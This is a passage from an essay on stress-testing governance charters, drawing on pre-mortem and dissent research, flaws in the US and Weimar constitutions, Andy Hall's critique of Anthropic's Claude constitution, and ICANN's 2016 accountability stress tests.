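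Other researchers, at Michigan Technological University, measured how 52 Army cadets performed in six timed field exercises. The cadets worked in teams, using a short pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military check of the plan for the rest. With the pre-mortem, the teams broke fewer rules and fixated less on one approach, and they took no longer. *Premortem light*, a talk about the fieldwork, also reports better plans. These results are encouraging, but the cadets learned within minutes whether a plan worked, whereas a flaw in a charter may do no harm for years.

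The same group of experiments compared pre-mortems with asking people for the worst-case scenario. Among 72 people reviewing plans for an engineering task, the two prompts produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but the kinds differed. Among 82 people with a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons than the worst-case prompt. Since the prompts direct attention to different things, a group with an extra half hour could reasonably use both.

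Gallop and Bischoff came closest to measuring whether people find real flaws. In their 2016 experiment, which Collins describes in detail, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers reviewed a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. They randomly assigned people to teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or pre-mortems, and gave the teams 45 minutes. A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams listed more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They also identified more of the serious surprises that the original planners had missed.

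This is the best evidence for the method, although it has limits. With teams of that size, there can't have been more than 25. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the research, reports that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it didn't in the others. The comparison may also have made the pre-mortem look better than it is. Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, notes in a paper on conflict and creativity that brainstormers are traditionally told not to criticise ideas. If Gallop and Bischoff's brainstorming teams followed that rule, lifting it might have produced some of the gain.

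Records from real projects are harder to interpret. EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, which identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems, and later reviews using topic lists added the other 112. But the pre-mortems came first, so they were credited with every obvious risk. Roughly a fifth of the risks in each group were serious, so the pre-mortems had missed around 20 serious ones. EFCOG doesn't report how many of the risks came true, so we can't separate real flaws from false alarms.

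A language model could also perform the pre-mortem, but a single request may give a poor list. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models which factual questions their forecasts of basketball games and news events would depend on, then generated many separate forecasts and extracted the questions on which these disagreed. The predicted and actual questions overlapped less than they would have if the two lists had been pooled and randomly split again. The models were mostly small, and forecasting a basketball game differs greatly from analysing a charter. Still, comparing many independent answers gave much better results, and this method resembles Klein's rule that people should write alone before they talk.

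### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they personally think of it. Organisations used the technique long before pre-mortems, and researchers have studied it more. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises more than 20 years of research in which groups performed better using devil's advocacy than following expert advice without any conflict. Dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents a rival plan, improved performance too. Schwenk's earlier meta-analysis of the laboratory results, published in 1990, also favoured devil's advocacy over an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

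An assigned critic therefore seems better than unchallenged advice, but a critic who sincerely disagrees may be better still. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who faced a real dissenter with people who faced an appointed devil's advocate. Those facing an advocate knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's view. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than the advocate did in any of these three conditions. In earlier research, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held.

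Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. A real dissenter can answer back and may change their mind or refuse to. Nemeth also complains, in an extract published by Spirituality & Health as *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), that people want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

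Varol (2018) goes further, arguing that devil's advocacy doesn't work because groups with an appointed advocate produce hardly more original thinking than groups with no dissenter. That conclusion is too strong given Schwenk's results. The two lines of research used different comparisons and measures, and reviewers of a charter care more about whether an objection is correct than whether it is original.

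An experiment on losing investments helps reconcile them. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), people first stated how they would divide money between two options. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Groups with both an advocate and real disagreement became less inclined to persist with a losing choice. The role seems to have helped members who already disagreed to be heard, but it couldn't create real disagreement in groups that had none.

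In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. The task had a right answer, but groups could find it only by combining facts that different members held. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did much better, even when no member had started with the right answer. If drafting a charter is similar, drafters could gain from a reviewer who disagrees with them, even when that reviewer's own proposal is bad.

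A pre-mortem combines both kinds of dissent, because participants imagine the failure but can give reasons they believe. None of these experiments compared a pre-mortem with a real dissenter. Pre-mortems probably work best when people already have doubts, as the silent team member in Klein's example did. If everyone believes in the charter, they will all be playing devil's advocate.

### Which failures insiders would name

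The participants in these experiments did not risk offending someone who could end their careers, but charter drafters often do. A pre-mortem will therefore reveal less about a charter when describing a possible failure means accusing such a person.

Deadlock is the easiest failure to name because people can raise it without accusing anyone. Founders, investors and lawyers all dislike a company that can't decide anything, and most have sat on a divided committee. They are less likely to say exactly how deadlock would happen. "The committee couldn't agree" is a plausible reason for failure, but someone still has to trace the clauses to discover that two resignations would give one member a veto.

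Insiders will also name some succession failures. In one of Klein's sessions at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. It is fairly easy to say that a respected leader might retire or die. It is harder to say that the leader's preferred successor would be dangerous, particularly if the successor is present, and hardest to say that the designers shouldn't have trusted the current leader.

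People in a pre-mortem will readily raise capture by outsiders. Gandhi and colleagues found that participants tend to blame forces beyond their control, and a predatory investor or an overbearing government fits that pattern. The failure insiders have most reason to leave out is capture by the founders in the room. Employees depend on the founders for promotion, outside lawyers depend on them for work, and the founders may sincerely regard their own control as the safeguard.

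Klein's standard pre-mortem procedure gives dissenters little protection. Participants read their reasons aloud, so everyone knows who wrote what. The project manager speaks first and later decides what to change, and for a charter that person may well be a founder or a founder's lawyer. Telling participants that the project failed spectacularly can also lead them to overlook capture, because a company whose safety committee approves everything may look very successful for years.

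To improve the pre-mortem, the leader can ask participants to assume the capture has already happened: "It is four years from now. The committee has approved all 40 releases, and the founders have got everything they wanted. How did that happen?" Participants can hand in their reasons for one person to read out, as Law Department Management Blog's *Conduct a "premortem" at the start of a major project* recommends, although in a group of five, people may still guess who wrote what. Each founder could also write down how the other founders might take control, which gives them a selfish reason to be thorough.

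Choosing the right people probably matters more than any of this. The research on dissent supports inviting people who really object to the draft. For the invented committee, they might include a safety researcher who thinks it too weak and a sales director who thinks it a nuisance. EFCOG's wild cards would also be useful because they don't depend on the founders, but an outsider with no strong opinion of the draft may have little to say against it. Someone other than a founder should then decide which reasons need an answer.

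Drafters also have to decide whether to keep a record. Miller and Rosenblum, who ran pre-mortems on American defence strategies, found them very useful. In about two dozen reviews of military concepts that Miller led, the reviewers always learned something new. But Miller and Rosenblum warn that the list of problems may leak, that opponents can use it to attack the plan, and that participants may use the exercise to water the plan down. They therefore held their pre-mortems quietly in trusted groups, with nothing in writing. People are more candid that way, but nobody can later check whether the group foresaw a failure or whether the drafters ignored a warning. For a charter, a dated list of the possible reasons for failure and the drafters' replies, without names, would preserve most of the candour and still leave evidence.

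Timing limits what drafters can do with the answers. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's guess that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted generally won't cause anyone to abandon it, but will probably lead to some useful tweaks. Tweaks can repair a tie-breaking clause or add a deadline for filling a seat, but they can't do much about founders who control appointments, because the parties have often spent months negotiating that control by the time a draft is nearly ready to sign. A group that wants a pre-mortem to deal with capture should hold one before the founders have agreed who appoints whom.

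## What constitutional debates foresaw and what they missed

Opponents of a draft constitution will criticize it candidly without a pre-mortem, because they have no loyalty to the drafters and win votes by showing how someone could abuse the text. Conventions and ratification campaigns therefore work as adversarial tests. The speeches and letters are dated, so readers can also check what people foresaw without hindsight bias. But opponents lose very little by raising false alarms, and they win more votes by describing a remote danger as certain.

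People often found flaws in a draft and adopted it anyway. In the campaign over the United States Constitution in 1787 and 1788, its opponents, the Anti-Federalists, complained that key provisions were ambiguous, including the clause that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Antifederalists’ Victory* (2025) adds that nearly all the Constitution's supporters, the Federalists, objected to some part of the text. They backed it because they thought a stronger union mattered more.

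### One ballot for two offices

Under the original Constitution, the states appointed electors, and each elector voted for two people without saying which of them should be president. The person with the most votes became president if a majority of the electors had voted for them, and the runner-up became vice-president. If two people with a majority tied, the House of Representatives chose between them.

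Delegates gave each elector a second vote because they feared that electors would all back someone from their own state, and they required at least one of the two votes to go to a candidate from elsewhere. They had little earlier thinking to draw on. James Madison had studied why past confederacies failed, but about a month before the convention he admitted that he had "scarcely ventured" to form an opinion on the executive (*Picking the President*, 2016).

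*Alexander Hamilton to James Wilson*, a letter of 25 January 1789, describes how John Adams, the favourite for vice-president, could become president even though almost everyone wanted George Washington. This would happen if every elector voted for Adams and a few enemies of the new system withheld their votes from Washington. Hamilton wrote that "Every body is aware of that defect". By then the states had already ratified the Constitution, and the first electors would vote ten days later.

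Hamilton proposed that some electors waste their second votes, and he calculated how many Adams could lose. The states from New Hampshire to Delaware, leaving out New York, had 41 electors, and the states further south had 32. Even if the whole South united behind another candidate for vice-president, Adams could lose eight votes and still beat that candidate by 33 to 32, finishing second to Washington. Hamilton had asked friends in Connecticut and New Jersey to throw away two votes each, and he suggested that Wilson's state, Pennsylvania, lose three or four. Washington won the vote of every elector, and Adams came second.

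The letter names both the faulty rule and a way to exploit it. It doesn't mention ties, although the same arithmetic produces a tie when everyone who votes for one member of a pair also votes for the other. The convention had considered ties and written a rule for them, but it hadn't anticipated organised parties whose electors would all vote for the same pair.

Hamilton's workaround depended on private letters and careful counting, and it soon failed twice. In 1796, Federalist electors in New England withheld so many votes from Adams's running mate that Thomas Jefferson, the leader of the opposing party, came second and became Adams's vice-president. In 1800, Jefferson's own party failed to withhold any, so he and his running mate, Aaron Burr, tied with 73 votes each.

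The choice then passed to the House, where each state had one vote and a candidate needed nine of the 16 states to win. Jefferson had eight, Burr had six, and two delegations were evenly split. Eight states were enough to block Jefferson, and Burr's six plus the two split delegations made eight. As in the invented safety committee, the fixed threshold gave a missing vote the same effect as a vote against. The House voted 35 times without a result. On 17 February 1801, about two weeks before Adams's term ended, several Federalists abstained and Jefferson won on the 36th ballot. The Constitution did not make clear who would have governed if the deadlock had outlasted Adams's term.

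The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, requires electors to vote separately for president and vice president. It fixed a flaw that allowed running mates to tie, which had been found earlier but left in place until it caused a crisis. One sentence in the original draft would have fixed it in 1787. The amendment kept the rule that the House chooses the president, with one vote per state, when no candidate has an electoral majority. With 50 states, that vote could now split 25 to 25.

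### A hostile president in Weimar

Germany's 1919 constitution, drafted by the jurist Hugo Preuss, is a case of capture. The monarchy had fallen after the First World War, and an elected assembly met in Weimar to establish a republic. Article 48, as translated in Consider the Source New York's *Document 3*, let the president "take the measures necessary" when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and temporarily suspend seven articles on basic rights. The president needed a minister to countersign his measures and had to report them without delay to the parliament, the Reichstag, which could revoke them. A later law was to settle the details.

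The Independent Social Democrats, a party to the left of the government, opposed having a president at all. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1919*, a day-by-day chronicle of the assembly, dates the debate on the president's emergency powers to 5 July. Historians report that Oskar Cohn, a lawyer in that party, asked what would happen if a supporter of the deposed Hohenzollern royal family, perhaps a general, became head of state.

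An official index of the debates, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, confirms that Cohn spoke that day on emergency rule, detention without trial and the president's command of the army. It lists only subjects and page numbers, so it can't confirm his wording. If the reports are accurate, he came very close to predicting what happened in 1925, when voters elected Paul von Hindenburg, a monarchist and a field marshal of the old imperial army.

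The assembly also debated barring members of the former ruling families from the presidency, but the final text didn't exclude them. An exclusion wouldn't have kept out Hindenburg, who belonged to no ruling family. Cohn's reported question was a better test than this proposal because it concerned what any hostile president could do with the powers.

The majority had reasons for keeping the article. *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* (Endo, 2024), a study of the arguments over the clause, recounts Preuss's view that the threat of civil war and the crisis over the peace treaty required a government with as much freedom to act as possible. The historian Stibbe explains that centrist parties justified exceptional powers mainly as a defence of democracy. They imagined Article 48 being used against enemies of the republic and gave less weight to the possibility that such an enemy might use it.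 The assembly adopted the constitution by 262 votes to 75, with the Independent Social Democrats and the right-wing parties against.

They also expected to settle the details in a later law. The jurist Carl Schmitt, whose 1924 lecture Endo summarises, thought this promised law was the assembly's most important answer to worries about such broad powers. The Reichstag never passed it. In 1923 Preuss saw no hurry, because he still wanted the president to have wide discretion. In May 1925, a few weeks after Hindenburg's election and five months before his own death, he warned that people could misuse a provision for protecting the constitutional order to undermine it, and said the law was urgently needed.

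Schmitt's lecture also described the combination of powers that later defeated the main safeguard. The Reichstag could revoke an emergency measure, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag, and new elections could take up to 60 days. Schmitt pointed out that the committee sitting in the meantime could neither revoke measures nor dismiss ministers. Testing pairs of disturbances reveals this kind of gap. Someone who examined Article 48 alone would have marked it as adequate because the Reichstag could revoke emergency measures.

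In July 1930, the Reichstag rejected a finance bill, and Hindenburg issued it as an emergency decree. The Reichstag revoked the decree by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved it the same day, and the government reissued the decree before the election. Emergency decrees then largely replaced legislation:

| Year | Emergency decrees | Ordinary laws | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
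| 1931 | 44 | 34 | 41 |
| 1932 | 60 | 5 | 13 |

In February 1933, after a fire damaged the Reichstag building, President Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and allowed the police to hold people without trial. He had made Adolf Hitler chancellor the month before, and the Nazis used the decree to arrest their opponents.

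Historians disagree about how much the text is to blame for this. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* calls the article a fatal flaw, but notes that Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, used it 63 times in 1923 and 1924 and gave up the powers each time. Stirk (2002) argues in *Hugo Preuss, German Political Thought and the Weimar Constitution* that the fault lay in later reinterpretations of the president's role, which went against what Preuss and the assembly intended.

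Stirk's argument may clear Preuss of authoritarian leanings, but the clause was still badly drafted. The power it granted was safe only while its holder shared the drafters' intentions, so a hostile successor could abuse it. Better wording might not have saved the republic, though. By the summer of 1932, Nazis and Communists together held most seats in the Reichstag, so no democratic government could have won a majority. Endo thinks the republic would have fallen even earlier without emergency powers.

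Critics had therefore identified the danger of a hostile president, but the majority left the flaw in. The assembly missed another flaw in the same article. Because uprisings and strikes had cut Weimar off from the outside world for a time, two delegates proposed letting state governments take temporary emergency measures when there was no time to wait for the president. In 1922 Bavaria's government used this provision to resist a national law to protect the republic. Preuss later wrote that the assembly would have reworded or dropped the provision if anyone had foreseen this. The two delegates had planned for an unreachable national government without considering that a state government might act in bad faith.

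### When the president dies or can't serve

The American drafters were much more precise about Senate vacancies than about presidential ones. Under the text in the Jack Miller Center's *The Constitutional Convention*, if a senator resigned while the state legislature was in recess, the governor could appoint a replacement to serve until the legislature next met. If the president died, resigned, was removed or became unable to discharge "the Powers and Duties of the said Office", "the Same" would pass to the vice-president. "The Same" could mean the office or only its powers and duties.

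An earlier draft said more clearly that the vice-president would exercise the president's powers until the president recovered or the country chose a new one. Near the end of the convention, a committee tidying the language merged this with another provision and lost the distinction. This is a good reason to rerun old tests after every edit, even one meant only to improve the style.

President William Henry Harrison died in April 1841, a month into his term. Vice-President John Tyler took the presidential oath and insisted that he was now president, not a vice-president with extra duties. Some members of Congress disagreed, but both houses soon accepted his claim, and later vice-presidents followed his example.

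Tyler's reading settled what happened when a president died, but it made illness harder to deal with, because if the whole office passed to the vice-president, a sick president might not get it back. James Garfield was incapacitated for most of the 79 days between being shot in 1881 and dying, and his vice-president did not take over. Woodrow Wilson's vice-president did not take over either, after Wilson had a severe stroke in 1919.

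John Dickinson of Delaware foresaw part of this. Madison's notes record that on 27 August 1787 he asked what "disability" covered and who would be the judge of it, but they record no answer. His question meets the strict standard for foresight because he identified both the rule and what it lacked. The convention did not fill the gap, which remained for 180 years.

The Constitution also provided no way to replace a vice-president. The post fell vacant 16 times before 1967. When John F. Kennedy's assassination left it empty in November 1963, the next two people in line for the presidency were 71 and 86 years old. A Senate subcommittee under Birch Bayh of Indiana began hearings on the problem early in 1964. They led to the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1967. Its first section confirms Tyler's reading that the vice-president becomes president when a president dies, resigns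 or is removed. Its second lets the president nominate a new vice-president, whom both houses of Congress must confirm. Its third lets presidents hand over their powers and later take them back.

The fourth section answers Dickinson. The vice-president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments can declare the president unable to serve, which makes the vice-president acting president. If the president disputes this and they persist, Congress decides. Keeping the president out takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so with everyone present, 34 of the 100 senators can restore the president. The designers were plainly guarding against a disloyal vice-president, but the rule also makes an unfit president with a loyal cabinet hard to displace.

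The second section soon proved useful. Vice-President Spiro Agnew resigned in October 1973, and Congress confirmed Gerald Ford as his replacement. When Richard Nixon resigned the following August, Ford became president. Under the old rules, the vice-presidency would have stayed empty, and the presidency would have gone to the Speaker of the House, who belonged to the other party.

Legal scholars still find gaps in Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. It requires the vice-president's participation, so nobody can invoke it if that office is vacant or the vice-president is also incapacitated. It doesn't settle whether acting department heads count towards the required cabinet majority, or whether a president who learned of the plan could stop it by dismissing department heads. Some readers find the text unclear about who is in charge during the four days when the vice-president and cabinet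 may contest a president's claim to have recovered.

The amendment lets Congress name another body to take the cabinet's place, and Albert Gore of Tennessee objected in 1965 that a vice-president might be able to choose between the two. Bayh replied that the new body would replace the cabinet. The Senate approved the text by 68 votes to 5, knowingly accepting some doubt about the new wording to fix the old flaws it cared about most.

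### How often the critics were right

Three cases are enough to show that critics sometimes foresaw a failure, but too few to show how often. The Anti-Federalists are the obvious group to study because they published so many predictions. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Were the Anti-Federalists Unduly Suspicious or Insightful Political Thinkers?* reports that they expected federal courts to push state courts aside and feared the new government would use vague clauses to overwhelm people with taxes. According to the same source, some of their predictions came true quickly and others took years.

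Many of these predictions are hard to score. Federal power grew enormously, but much of that growth followed a civil war, new amendments and an industrial economy, and many Americans welcomed it. Drafters can do little with a warning about "consolidation" that could come true at any time and through any clause. Some specific warnings were wrong. At Virginia's ratifying convention, George Mason argued that the federal capital, which no state would control, might become a sanctuary for criminals.

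*The Antifederalists Were (Mostly) Right*, a University of Pennsylvania thesis, takes a more systematic approach by comparing the Anti-Federalists' objections with modern survey data from the Pew Research Center. That can show whether Americans now share their worries, but not whether their predictions came true, because people may worry about presidential power even if no president has overthrown the constitution.

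Critics' influence on the text is easier to show. *Return of the Skeptics* (2018) credits Anti-Federalist scepticism with changes before ratification. The best-known change, the Bill of Rights, took effect later, in 1791, after several states had ratified the Constitution but recommended amendments. The critics had found an omission and had enough votes in closely divided states to get it corrected. Cohn's party in Weimar lacked that leverage because the majority could adopt the constitution without its support.

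Comparative research covers many more constitutions but doesn't isolate the effect of hostile questioning. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), found that about half of national constitutions last less than two decades. Constitutions tended to survive longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed and produced by a more inclusive process.

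In *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi examined 138 constitutions from 1974 to 2011. Countries that allowed more public participation in making their constitution were more democratic afterwards, and participation in drafting mattered far more than participation in ratification. This fits Kahneman's guess that a pre-mortem just before adoption produces only tweaks. However, governments that involve the public early may already be democratizing, and people who take part in drafting aren't necessarily looking for ways the draft could fail.

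### Hall's case against Claude's constitution

Anthropic has borrowed the word "constitution" for the document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, and published a revised version in January 2026. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Andy Hall (2026) argues that the document isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will.

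Hall draws three requirements from political history. Power must be divided, as it was between the consuls, senate and assemblies of the Roman Republic. The people with power must have reasons to keep to the arrangement. After 1688, for instance, English kings needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms, and knew that Parliament could remove them. The arrangement must also outlast its founders. Frederick the Great of Prussia favoured religious tolerance and a free press, but nothing bound his successors to his values. Hall thinks Anthropic's document resembles Frederick's rule, and asks what would happen to the company's values after a stock market listing, a takeover or a change of leadership.

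The document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Hall objects that Anthropic could retrain Claude to approve of whatever the company does. Claude's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard against the people who control its training, although it could still hinder a customer or a rogue employee.

A defender of Anthropic can reply that Hall is testing the wrong document. Claude's constitution guides a model's behaviour, whereas the certificate of incorporation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust agreement set out who controls the company. Those documents do divide power. Hall wrote that Anthropic still chose its own board members, but by October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats.

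This reply answers much of the complaint about separation but less of the complaint about outside enforcement, because the company and its large stockholders are the main parties who can enforce the trust. Hall wants an enforcer that the company cannot dismiss or override. The enforcer need not be a government, and an independent trust or an insurer with the right to audit the company would do.

He also answers practical objections, such as the worry that a company that restrains itself will fall behind. He replies that it could promise to accept outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept an equivalent. That promise also needs testing, because if all three companies make it in the same words, each may wait for the others to go first. The text would have to state whether a conditional promise counts as a commitment.

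As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven members whose only task is to prevent an AI dictatorship. It would have a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. Either the board or a petition by employees could delay a release for 90 days pending an independent review. The proposal leaves open who appoints and replaces the members. If Anthropic does, a new chief executive could fill the board with friends. If the members choose their own successors, nobody outside can correct a bad choice. With six members, a tied vote would let a release go ahead unless enough employees signed a petition. The contract would also have to specify what happens if the review isn't finished after 90 days. If the release can then proceed, the company only has to wait, and if the board can keep renewing the delay, it can block the release permanently.

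## ICANN's 37 written stress tests

Drafters can test their own text with questions like those about Hall's board before anyone adopts it. In 2015 and 2016, the people redesigning ICANN, the Californian nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, did this with 37 scenarios and published the answers. The new rules took effect in 2016, so readers can now check those answers against ten years of events.

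### Who asked for the tests

ICANN decides what goes into the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com, .org and .uk. Until 2016 it did this under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Officials there approved each new entry, largely as a formality. Their real power was that they could give the contract to another organisation.

In 2014 the department announced that it wanted to give up this role. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining the Multi-stakeholder Plan for Transitioning the Internet Assigned Number Authority*, the department required that the new arrangement keep the internet secure and open and not put a government-led or intergovernmental body in charge.

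Steve DelBianco, head of the internet trade association NetChoice, suggested stress tests at an ICANN meeting in Singapore. In testimony to Congress that April, DelBianco (2014) proposed using them to check any new accountability mechanism. The Register's *US govt tells ICANN* printed 12 scenarios that businesses had drafted by December, ranging from insolvency to subversion by governments. It also reported that Lawrence Strickling, the responsible Commerce Department official, had warned that ICANN would have to become more accountable before any handover and that the process should include stress testing. The charter of the working group that drafted ICANN's new rules also required the tests.

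According to The Register, ICANN's chief executive and chairman both opposed letting an independent body make rulings that the board would have to follow. But the government could extend the old contract for up to four years if it was dissatisfied. NetChoice (2016) adds that a congressional committee backed a bill that would allow the handover only if ICANN adopted the community's proposals. ICANN therefore couldn't easily become independent while ignoring the testers' findings.

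### From 25 contingencies to 37 tests

The working group began with 25 contingencies raised in earlier public comments. ICANN's *ST-WP*, the workspace of the volunteers who ran the tests, shows that they sorted these into five categories: financial crisis, operational failure, legal action, failure of accountability within ICANN, and failure of accountability to outsiders. By May 2015, when DelBianco (2015) testified again, there were 26 tests. The added test supposed that ICANN's staff, while carrying out an approved policy, had replaced it with their own preferences.

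The other 11 came from people who had read the drafts. Members of the public and of the working group's discussion list prompted five, on lawsuits in California, the enforcement of contracts, and a representative who votes against instructions. The Commerce Department asked for four. ICANN's board, which had sent the drafters 156 questions, prompted one, and a law firm suggested one. These readers noticed important omissions in the original 25 contingencies, which included capture of ICANN by one group but not capture of a group by some of its own members. The Commerce Department added that test, and the law firm suggested one on a deadlock over changing the bylaws, which the original list had also left out.

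ICANN's *Annex 15* (2016) contains the full results. The drafters wanted scenarios that were plausible but not necessarily probable, and they assigned no probabilities. Their charter didn't require any, and they wanted to know whether the community could challenge ICANN's response to an event, which doesn't depend on how likely the event is. This was sensible, because the members would probably never have agreed on the chance of a takeover by governments. But a global recession and a single rogue vote each count as one test, so the results don't show which flaw to repair first.

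Each test states a scenario and its consequences, then lists the existing rules that apply in one column and the proposed rules in another. Each column ends with a verdict on whether its rules are adequate. In seven tests, the drafters found that the existing rules would become inadequate once ICANN's contract with the US government ended. For example, only that contract barred ICANN from passing its duties to a third party without the government's consent.

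### Changed missions, capture and paralysis

The new rules gave powers to five groups within ICANN, known together as the Empowered Community. These groups represent governments, ordinary internet users, and the organisations concerned with generic domains, country domains and internet addresses. The governments' committee, the GAC, lists nine powers, including rejecting ICANN's budget, blocking changes to its bylaws and removing the entire board. The rules also made the decisions of ICANN's independent review process binding.

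The five groups can act only if enough of them agree. The journalist Murphy (2025) explains in *ICANN’s mighty overlord flexes on transparency* that three must support a formal request for the board to reconsider a decision, and no more than one may object. A request therefore fails if two groups object or three do nothing.

In test 10, an officer acts against ICANN's mission. In test 24, a chief executive whom the board has just hired carries out a "strategic review" and concludes that ICANN should take on a wider mission. The board approves the plan without the community's agreement. Under the old rules, the main deterrent was the risk of losing the American contract. Under the new rules, the community could reject the budget or the strategic plan, and independent reviewers could overturn a decision that went beyond a more tightly worded mission. The drafters judged this combination adequate.

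Test 24 is a realistic succession test because the new chief executive need not be dishonest. An ambitious person takes the job, and the directors don't want to overrule someone they have just chosen. But none of the 37 tests starts with a vacant post. The board's January 2015 list of risks included key staff leaving without a clear succession plan. The volunteers classified this as an operational failure and never wrote a scenario for it.

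Test 12 covers the capture of ICANN by one or several groups. The drafters thought the new rules adequate because no group could use the community's powers alone. That stops a single group from misusing those powers, but helps less if two groups have fallen under the same influence, because they could then block the others from challenging a decision that favours them.

In test 33, which the Commerce Department requested, some members take over one of ICANN's groups by packing a working group or an election. The drafters acknowledged that a captured group might refuse to reform its own rules. Their remedy was to let the members who had lost out challenge any board decision based on the group's advice. They called this adequate provided that the board and the reviewers interpreted the bylaws' requirement for open, transparent and "bottom-up" policymaking as covering how a group reached its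 decisions internally. Their verdict therefore relies partly on the board, whose decision the losing members would be challenging. A sentence in the bylaws could have settled whether the requirement covers internal decisions.

In test 13, someone paralyses ICANN by overusing its appeals process. The old rules seemed adequate, partly because appeals were too expensive and too limited in scope to bring often. The new rules made appeals cheaper and broader, which helps people with genuine complaints but also makes obstruction easier. The drafters admitted this and did not call the new rules adequate. They relied on the reviewers' ability to dismiss frivolous claims and limit the length of proceedings. A shorter exercise might have recorded the cheaper appeals only as an improvement.

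In Test 37, the drafters deliberately accepted a deadlock. Under the old bylaws, two thirds of the directors could change any bylaw without consulting anyone. The new rules let the community block a change, which leaves the existing text in force. The drafters thought this would push the board to persuade the community or modify its proposal.

In test 22, the board breaks the bylaws or ignores a review ruling. Under the old rules, these rulings weren't binding, and the threat of losing the contract was about to disappear. The new rules let the community ask a court to enforce a ruling and, if that failed, dismiss the whole board. The drafters judged the new rules adequate because of the power to dismiss the board. They didn't consider whether enough of the five groups would ever agree to use it, and no test covers who would run ICANN after a dismissal.

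### The governments' vote

Test 18 began as part of DelBianco's testimony in 2014 and caused the most argument. The governments' committee advises the board, and under the old bylaws the board had to try to find a "mutually acceptable solution" if it disagreed with the advice. The committee gave formal advice only by consensus, meaning that no government objected. DelBianco imagined the committee switching to majority voting. It had 134 members, but usually no more than 60 came to a meeting, so a majority of 31 governments could have advised the board to remove a country's domain from the root zone.

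A writer on CircleID, a website about internet policy, compared this to a fairy tale. The committee would first have to agree by consensus to stop requiring it, and the United States and its allies would refuse. Nine of ICANN's 16 voting directors, who came from many constituencies, would then have to accept the advice. Even then, the operators of the internet's other root servers might keep using the old list.

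DelBianco replied that the first step was wrong. A simple majority of the committee members present could change any of its operating principles, including the one on consensus. Another commenter pointed out that such a change also needed 60 days of consultation and a second vote, so the governments in favour of consensus would have to miss two meetings in a row. DelBianco's reading of the rules showed that the switch was possible, and his critics gave good reasons to think it unlikely. Because the working group had decided not to use probabilities, it mattered only that the switch was possible.

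In response, the drafters changed the bylaws so that the board would have to look for a mutually acceptable solution only if no government had formally objected to the advice. Rejecting such advice would take the votes of 60% of the directors, which means ten of the board's 16, one more than a bare majority. The change gave governments slightly more influence when they were unanimous, but less when they weren't.

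The fix also lets a single government deny special weight to advice that all the others support, because advice needs every government's agreement to carry that weight. Several governments, including Brazil and France, objected that the change interfered with how they made their own decisions. The drafters replied in part that the committee could still decide how its members raise objections. The committee had never switched to majority voting when the amendment was adopted, so it is hard to say whether the risk of capture that the drafters addressed was real.

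### The verdicts, and who gave them

The drafters didn't use a fixed scale, but their verdicts on the proposed rules fall into five groups:

| Verdict on the proposed rules | Tests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 1, 2, 10, 12, 14, 18, 19, 22–31, 36 | 18 |
| Possibly adequate, or adequate on a condition | 15, 16, 33 | 3 |
| Helpful or an improvement, but short of adequate | 3–9, 11, 20 | 9 |
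| Effects described without a verdict on adequacy | 13, 17, 32, 34, 35, 37 | 6 |
| Inadequate | 21 | 1 |

The proposal therefore clearly passed just under half of its tests. It clearly failed only one, test 21, in which a government demands control of its country's domain from whoever runs it. The drafters knew the community would have no adequate way to challenge ICANN if ICANN gave in. They left the flaw in because another working group had asked them not to create an appeal for country domains, whose operators were developing their own policy.

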